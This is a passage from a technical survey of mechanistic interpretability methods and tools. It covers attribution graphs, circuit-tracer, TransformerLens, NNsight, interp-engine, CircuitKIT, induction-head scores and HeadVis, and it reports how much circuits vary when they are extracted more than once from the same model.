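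The next step is to compute an edge from each active feature s to each later feature or output t:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (effect on t's input per unit of s)

The second factor adds up every route from s to t that passes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but no other feature. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a Texas feature, so the edge is 2. If the Texas feature's other incoming edges add up to 3, its total input is 5, and the Dallas feature supplied 40% of it. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Barez and colleagues point out that computing these edges doesn't require a corrupted prompt, unlike the edge scores in EAP and EAP-IG. The edges are also exact, but only while attention and normalisation stay frozen.

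The transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly, so the researchers add an error node for each layer and token. Each node holds the difference y − ŷ, which makes the graph match the original model's computation exactly on this prompt. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can see that something outside the dictionary affected the answer but can't trace where it came from.

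Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore computes incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. Pruning then removes most of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other is

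B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct effects, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. If Dallas supplies 40% of Texas's input and Texas supplies 50% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, that path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

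An interactive display lets researchers click on a node to see its connections and the text that activates it. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, one path runs from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, although it also uses a more direct shortcut.

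The graph describes a model with transcoders in it, so the last step is to intervene on features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". They finalized their feature labels and groups before running these tests. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes some of the agreement between features automatic, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

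### How much does a graph explain?

Ameisen and colleagues score each graph in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit, measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than errors. On one prompt, the CLT and PLT graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT graph had a much higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37). On a disguised request to write malware, almost every node over the disguised words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

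A high score doesn't guarantee that the original model works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the version behind the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes.

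### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which builds and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions. It needs only a prompt and the names of a model and a set of transcoders. By default, it traces up to ten of the most likely next tokens, but users can also trace a logit difference.

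The first release supported Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues later tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The supported models now include these:

| Model | Size | Available transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | PLT and CLT |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | PLT and CLT |
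| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | PLT |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | PLT |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | CLT |

The last two rows come from PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page. Circuit-tracer can also run models through a library called NNsight, which Gemma-3 requires and which adds support for most language models in Hugging Face's Transformers library. This option is still experimental, runs slower and uses more memory.

For a model with no existing transcoders, the user has to train one for every MLP block, because circuit-tracer doesn't train them. The user also has to supply a configuration file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes, and the text examples that most strongly activate each feature. In some cases they must also write code to load the weights.

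The Neuronpedia interface requires no programming. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues report that users can generate graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, with feature labels written by a language model, and can save and share the results.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B. The graph again contained Texas features, and the model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. This is good evidence that both models use an intermediate state on this prompt. It does not establish that their features or edges correspond one to one, because the researchers chose and labelled the Texas group separately in each model.

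### Explaining attention

A graph built with frozen attention weights doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. It therefore misses the matching step of induction, which researchers had already worked out in two-layer models.

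Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting a head's attention score into pairs of features. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, both of which depend linearly on the residual stream once normalisation is fixed. If the query position contains features uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the key position contains features vⱼ with activations bⱼ, then

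attention score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and each term gives the contribution of one pair. In the Aunt Sally example, important heads matched on features for names and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

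Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to an edge. To keep this manageable, they use SAEs instead of transcoders at every layer. Effects through the MLP blocks are therefore no longer linear, and the edges there may apply only to the prompt being studied.

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, builds what it calls complete replacement models. These use transcoders for the MLP blocks and replace the attention layers with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a large collection of small attention units of which only a few are active at a time. Each unit acts as an attention feature with its own attention pattern. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia now builds graphs from these features for Qwen3-1.7B, with circles for MLP features and triangles for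 attention features. Clicking a triangle lists the features at the query and key positions that contributed most to its attention score, both individually and in pairs. This explains the Lorsa unit's score, so researchers still need to check the explanation against the original attention heads.

### What this costs when comparing models

Training a dictionary for every model is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma-2 9B about 3,844 hours. EAP needs no training. Training a dictionary is easier to justify if researchers study many behaviours in the same model. PLTs have far fewer parameters than CLTs for the same number of features, and are already available for several model families.

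The dictionaries also need to be comparable, because a feature missing from one model's graph may be missing from the model itself or only from its dictionary. A CLT graph of Gemma-2 and a PLT graph of Qwen-3 would differ partly because the type of transcoder changes the graph, even within one model. Using PLTs for both would be better, though the available sets still use different activation functions.

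Each attribution graph covers only one prompt. In a joint review by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, the contributors compare these graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To describe a general algorithm, researchers have to combine graphs from many prompts, and so far they do this mostly by hand. This is difficult even within one model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Generating the graphs also takes time, because each requires attribution over the active features at every token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) treats 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation.

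Finally, features have no shared numbering. On Neuronpedia, attention feature 16198 in layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B has the label 'say "replace"', but the number only gives its position in that dictionary. Feature 500 in one model has no special relation to feature 500 in another, and even two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ. Crosscoders can avoid this by learning one dictionary for several models. With separate dictionaries, researchers have to match features by the text that activates them or by their effects on the output.

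## What software runs and displays the same analysis on many models?

Every transformer has attention layers, and nearly all have MLP blocks, so researchers can study these parts in a new model without training a dictionary first. The obstacle is that most open models come through Hugging Face's Transformers library, where each architecture has its own code and its own names for the parts. For example, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*), so a patching script written for one stops with an error on the other.

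Mistakes that produce no error message are worse. In some architectures a layer returns a tensor (a block of numbers), and in others it returns a tuple (a list whose first item is that tensor). Many scripts therefore take the first item of whatever the layer returns. Version 4.54 of the Transformers library switched Qwen and Llama layers from tuples to tensors. The first item of a tensor is the data for the first prompt in the batch, so an unchanged script could keep running with the wrong numbers. Dumas reports that the switch caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

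Reading the output of a single attention head is harder than reading the output of a layer, because a head usually has no module of its own. The attention code computes all the heads in a layer together and returns their sum, so software has to intercept the calculation before the heads' outputs are added up. The attention weights may also be unavailable, because fast implementations such as Flash Attention never store them in full. Dumas's software has to switch the model to a slower implementation to read them.

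Interpretability libraries provide hook points, which are named places in the computation where a researcher's code can read or overwrite an activation. To run one script on many models, a researcher needs the same hook points under the same names in all of them.

### TransformerLens

TransformerLens originally reimplemented each architecture within a single transformer program, so that `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` gave the first layer's attention pattern in any supported model. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work, and that any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. By version 2.0 the library covered about two dozen model families, and requests for others kept accumulating.

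TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter. The *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each adapter to define the model's configuration, a mapping from its parts to the standard names, and any reshaping its weights need. The release supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, though Larson describes support for Mamba and other designs that aren't pure transformers as a rough proof of concept. A verification suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model, and a public table lists the models that have passed.

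The new version of TransformerLens also produces different intermediate activations. Older versions adjusted the weights on loading, for example by merging the learned scale of each normalisation layer into the weights that follow it. These adjustments changed the activations but not the model's predictions. The new version loads the raw weights, and users who want the old treatment can switch on a compatibility mode, according to its migration guide. Researchers comparing activations across models need to use the same setting throughout, because even two copies of the same model will have different activations if only one has adjusted weights.

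### NNsight

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on large models. It reviews 184 interpretability papers and reports that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. Better open models existed but were hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory.

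NNsight separates the experiment from the code that runs the model. In one example, the researcher writes a few lines of ordinary Python that set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". In the 2024 design, NNsight records these lines as an "intervention graph" rather than running them immediately. The graph specifies which values to take out of the model's computation and which to put back in, and NNsight carries out each step when the model reaches the relevant module.

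Because the graph can be saved as a file, the researcher can also send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) by adding `remote=True`. NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share one copy, so they don't have to download the model or own the GPUs.

NNsight works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks, because it uses the model's existing modules. It also keeps each model's own module names, so the examples for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, use different paths to reach the layers of GPT-2 and Llama.

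Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin wrapper around NNsight that supplies common names. For example, `layers_output[5]` gives the output tensor of layer 5 in more than 50 model variants, whether the original code returns a tensor or a tuple. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions change the model's output, that skipping layers has the expected effects, and that attention weights sum to one where it can read them. These tests detected the change in version 4.54 on the day it came out. Dumas warns that they are sanity checks and may miss subtle bugs. In the 2025 version, access to queries, keys and values was still listed as future work, so analysing individual heads could still require code for each architecture.

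### interp-engine

In August 2026, Neuronpedia released its own library, interp-engine, which builds on vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. Interp-engine lets users read and write at 34 standard hook points, which have the same names in every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Its diagrams show where each point lies, and users can view two architectures side by side.

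Lin checked the library by comparing its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability tools and the plain Transformers library. Several of the other tools produced incorrect outputs, which Lin helped to fix. An apparent difference between two models can therefore come from the software, so a surprising result is worth repeating in a second library.

Lin reports that interp-engine finished a demonstration on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times faster than plain Transformers, and that its throughput on large models like this one can be more than 40 times higher. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a post introducing another tool built on vLLM, has the best figures for the other libraries. Its developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B while saving the residual stream at one layer. Their tool was 8.1 times faster than plain Transformers, 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM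 version, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. However, they had tuned it on the same cluster, and a newer version of NNsight matched it in a provisional test on a single GPU.

| | TransformerLens 3 | NNsight | interp-engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | An adapter gives each Hugging Face model the standard names | Uses each model's own names, and nnterp adds common ones | 34 standard hook points on top of vLLM |
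| Coverage | 48 architectures at release | Any PyTorch model | More than 50 models checked |
| Time relative to plain Transformers | About 5.5 times as long in the OPT-30B test | About 1.3 times as long in the same test, with an older version | About one-seventh in a demonstration on a large model |
| Checks | Compares each adapter's outputs with Hugging Face's | nnterp tests shapes and interventions on loading | Compares outputs with Hugging Face's and other tools' |

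These timings are for generating text, the task vLLM does best. Circuit discovery usually involves short runs on fixed prompts, often with a backward pass, so the ratios could be quite different. For patching heads in models that fit on one GPU, TransformerLens's speed is probably less of a problem than it looks in the table. It is less suitable for very large models, partly because version 3.0 came out without the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs.

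### CircuitKIT

Besides access to activations, a researcher needs a search algorithm, suitable prompts and a way to test the result. These usually come from separate projects with incompatible file formats. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library built on TransformerLens 2 that combines them. Its 13 discovery algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, all produce the same kind of record, which contains the task, the model, the algorithm, its settings and a score for every component. The evaluation code can read any such record, so a researcher can switch to another algorithm or model by changing only its name.

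CircuitKIT then offers six checks:

- how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers when everything outside it takes values from a corrupted prompt
- how much it recovers when everything outside it is zero or an average
- whether a different sample of prompts gives a similar circuit
- whether the result survives changes to the prompts, such as paraphrasing
- whether the circuit does better than other sets of components of the same size, including random ones
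- whether it also works on a related task

Many of the algorithms need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens. CircuitKIT can build these pairs from a spreadsheet and discard any whose token counts differ. In a test on refusals of harmful requests, it kept 265 of 334 rows. Models with different tokenisers may split the same sentence differently, so this filter could leave each model with a different set of prompts. A study comparing models should keep only the pairs that pass the filter for every model.

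Seth and colleagues tried six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit.

| Algorithm | Recovery with corrupted values outside | Recovery with zeros outside | Known heads found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 | 66 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 | 87 seconds |
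| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 | 140 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 | 55 minutes |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 | 63 seconds |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 | 25 seconds |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that chooses a different path between the two inputs. CD-T tracks, without gradients, how much each component contributes to the relevant part of the signal. CD-T scored well on both measures of recovery but ranked none of the known heads among its top 15, and 12 of its choices were MLP blocks. ACDC's poor result is weak evidence about the algorithm, because the test converted the edges it found into a fixed number of whole components.

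Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the IOI and greater-than tasks in six model families, changing only the model's name. The table shows their IOI results.

| Model | Recovery with corrupted values outside | Recovery with zeros outside | Performance relative to a random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 3.4 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
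| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | Random set failed |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2 times |

The circuits look almost equally good in the first column, but Gemma's looks like a failure in the second. These circuits are also very large. The one in Llama-3.2-1B keeps 371 of 528 components (70%), so a high recovery score is not impressive by itself. In Gemma, the same number of randomly chosen components did nearly as well as the circuit. The experiment shows that the same search runs on all six families, but not whether they share a circuit, because none of these scores compares one model's components with another's.

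### Rerunning published studies

Another approach is to repeat an entire finished study on other models. Lin and colleagues describe MechInterp-Replication, a framework by Zach Goldfine for doing this with a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The user names a paper and a model, and the agent does most of the replication, on the user's own computer if the model is small enough. The agent then submits the results to a shared collection in a standard format.

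Goldfine's first replication was a draft that repeated an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The framework was still in beta in April 2026, and Lin and colleagues hoped for a comparison with manual replications, among other improvements. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a replication failed because the original finding does not hold in the new model or because the agent made a mistake.

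### The induction score

Some questions about attention heads can be answered with a score, without a circuit search or a full replication. The induction score, for example, measures prefix matching, which is how strongly a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its previous occurrence.

The simplest test sequence has n different random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. A token at position i in the second half last occurred at position i − n, so an induction head should attend to position i − n + 1. If A(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j, then

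induction score = (1/n) Σᵢ A(i, i − n + 1), for i = n + 1 to 2n

Take the sequence "cup moss nine rail cup moss nine rail", treating each word as one token, and suppose that a head has these attention weights in the second half:

| Position and token | Previous occurrence | Token that followed it | Attention to that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, "cup" | 1 | 2, "moss" | 0.80 |
| 6, "moss" | 2 | 3, "nine" | 0.90 |
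| 7, "nine" | 3 | 4, "rail" | 0.70 |
| 8, "rail" | 4 | 5, "cup" | 0.60 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the positions available to it would score about 0.16. A head that attended only to the previous token, or only to the earlier copy of the current token, would score 0.

Real tests need longer sequences. If only two tokens repeated, as in "cup moss cup moss", the correct position would also be the previous token, so an ordinary previous-token head would get a perfect score. Longer sequences also lower the score a head gets by chance. With 50 tokens repeated once, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

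The calculation needs no corrupted prompt or gradients, and one run of the model on a sequence scores every head. But it uses only the attention weights, so it does not test copying, the other half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head.

### The Induction Mosaic and Neuronpedia

*Induction Mosaic*, a page on Neel Nanda's website, displays this score for every head in about 40 open models. Nanda gave each model repeated random tokens and drew the results as a heatmap, with one column per layer and one row per head number. The heatmaps are side by side, so a reader can see how many heads in each model score highly and how deep in the network they are. As with features, head numbers can't be compared between models. The collection also includes small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research, some of which have attention layers but no MLP blocks.

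Neuronpedia extended the idea in June 2026, when Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. Each page shows passages of text with the head's attention drawn on them, several measurements, and the tokens that the head most often attends from and to. The Head Finder search tool ranks all the heads in a model by a chosen measurement, such as the induction score.

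Lin and Chanin demonstrated it on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 192 heads (24 layers of 8). They ranked the heads by induction score and opened one of the highest-scoring ones. In a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", this head attends from each part of the name to the token that followed that part the previous time.

Nanda calculated the score on random tokens, whereas Neuronpedia uses ordinary text, where a head may also respond to grammar or meaning. A score of 0.6 on one site is therefore not equivalent to 0.6 on the other. Neuronpedia's own scores are easier to compare because it used the same text collection for all 37 models. However, the models divide that text into different tokens. Researchers can download the data and run their own comparisons.

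### Four heads examined with HeadVis

The Neuronpedia pages use HeadVis, an interface that Anthropic developed. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced it with studies of individual attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user typically starts with a chart of all the heads, picks one with an extreme score, and reads passages where it is active. HeadVis can also break down an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, using the method that Kamath and colleagues developed for attribution graphs.

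In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The induction score could not detect this because "gleam" was not a repeated token. The feature pairs showed that the head was matching sounds. The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as in ordinary induction.

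The same head also does some literal induction, so its score can be above zero, but the score doesn't measure the rhyming. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages. They report that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. Researchers who ranked heads by the token-based score alone could conclude that a model has few induction heads in its middle layers when it has many that match loosely.

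Another head turned out to have three unrelated jobs. An earlier study had found that it helps to measure the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed two further behaviours:

- The tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- It does something similar with long words, attending for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

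Token pairs from the three behaviours also formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the head's internal activations. The researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct, but they did not try the more direct test of splitting the head into three simpler heads that together reproduce it.

When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The passages and feature pairs had suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. A reader can learn roughly what a head does from a few examples and still be wrong about its limits.

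The next head seemed to do a single job, broader than the one originally described. Researchers had known it for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but the passages where it was most active contained no such questions. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention, and then copied it. Their best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on every passage.

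The last head, the most puzzling, often attended between places, people and teams, but not in the expected way. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, which they call same-set suppression. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and then state that all five are in a certain country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the city outside that country than to any of the others.

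The head's query and key vectors explain this result. After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a slightly positive similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship.

This still didn't account for much of what the head does on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for instance, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which has nothing to do with places. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia into the residual stream there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with the other African countries gave a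 median of 0.27. The same rule therefore seems to apply, but no one could have worked that out from the words alone. Other passages had no clear odd one out or were not about places, and Luger and colleagues believe they have explained only part of what the head does.

### What the open release leaves out

Two functions were especially useful for studying this last head. One shows the head's attention on any sentence the user types. The other ranks every head in the model by how strongly it attends from one chosen token to another, which is the kind of search needed to trace the Zambia features to their source. Luger and colleagues state that the open-source release includes neither function.

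Anthropic's public *headvis* code includes a finished interface for displaying data prepared in advance. The programs that prepare the data and respond to live requests are only outlines, with detailed specifications for the user to complete. Anthropic suggests giving them to Claude Code. The outline for live requests covers sentences typed by the user, but not ranking heads by a pair of tokens. Breaking attention down into features also requires a trained dictionary, such as a set of SAEs. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code.

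### From a high score to a circuit

Scores are most useful at the start of a comparison. Ranking the heads in 37 models takes little compute and reduces hundreds of heads per model to a handful worth examining. Ranking alone is not enough, as the HeadVis studies explain, because two heads with the same induction score may have different additional functions, and a head with a low score may perform a looser form of induction.

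The score also doesn't show which tasks a head contributes to. Wang and colleagues needed path patching to find out what the induction heads contribute to GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. In their four studies, Luger and colleagues changed the text and observed the attention, but did not remove a head to see whether the model's answers changed. A researcher who finds high-scoring heads in two models therefore has candidates for a shared circuit, but still has to use patching or ablation in each model to check whether they contribute to the same behaviour.

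## How much do circuits differ when extracted twice from one model?

Repeating a circuit search on the same model and task with fresh prompts gives different circuits. Two models can therefore yield different circuits for a task even if they work the same way. The difference between their circuits is weak evidence that the models work differently unless it is larger than the difference between repeated extractions from one of them.

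The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 140 distinct edges in total, so their IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43.

Circuit size affects the score. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit can score only 0.5. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits would score about 0.005 if each kept 1% of a model's edges, and about 0.18 if each kept 30%.

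### Changing the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. For their main test, they made 100 new prompt sets by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original set so that each new set repeated some and left out others. They ran EAP-IG on each set and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

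| What changed | Mean IoU | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new prompts did. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts. The paraphrasing figures also leave out subject–verb agreement, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

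Much of the variation arises because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

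Changing the method's settings can also change the circuit. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges when run with different replacement values and different ways of combining scores across prompts. The two circuits shared only three edges, an IoU of 0.086. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when the circuits are poor. For IOI in the same model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they hardly count as circuits for the task.

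Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean IoU is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average is well below 0.8.

### More than one valid circuit

More prompts would reduce the sampling noise, but the search might still return different circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its subnetworks on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

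They then tried to explain every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its neurons' activations.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that, under intervention, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible answers pass the same tests and more data does not help to choose between them.

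The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size. The median network had 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

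Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, where nobody can check every circuit. Their results still show that two circuits can differ without either being a mistake. Variation under resampling is weaker evidence of this, because noise could also cause it.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits that look different also work differently in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their task requires only copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next.

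The researchers made four versions of the task, each with words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in Pythia's training data. Each band contained 703 lowercase words, matched for length across the bands. A control version drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they drew new words three times and ran ACDC each time. Five models, five conditions and three draws gave 75 circuits, which took about 736 GPU-hours.

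The table compares circuits from the same condition with circuits from different conditions. The last column shows how much of the circuits' accuracy remained when the researchers kept only the edges found in all five conditions.

| Model | IoU, same condition | IoU, different conditions | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
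| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted for words in the same frequency band have an IoU of about 0.39, while a circuit for rare words and one for common words have an IoU of about 0.37. This gap is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between extractions. An IoU of 0.37 between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit therefore doesn't show that the model copies the two kinds of words in different ways.

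The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In the four larger models, they averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own condition and 86–95% on the others. Transfer depended on direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words keep more edges.

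The edges found in all five conditions were not enough to recover the circuits' accuracy, especially in the largest model. The edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of it in every model above 70M parameters. Much of this shared set is the familiar induction circuit.

A further test was whether a band's extra edges, those outside the strict five-condition core, help mainly on that band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The extra edges therefore help with copying in general.

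Finally, the researchers patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. At the best layer, the models with more than 70M parameters gave the first prompt's answer in at least 94% of cases, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This test does not depend on any extracted circuit, so it is good evidence that the model itself processes the bands similarly.

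The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of band. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits were only 2–15% accurate when they had the same number of edges as ACDC's. They needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the edges it selects may not connect into a working circuit. A study that used ACDC on one model and EAP-IG on another would mix differences between models with differences between algorithms.

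### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

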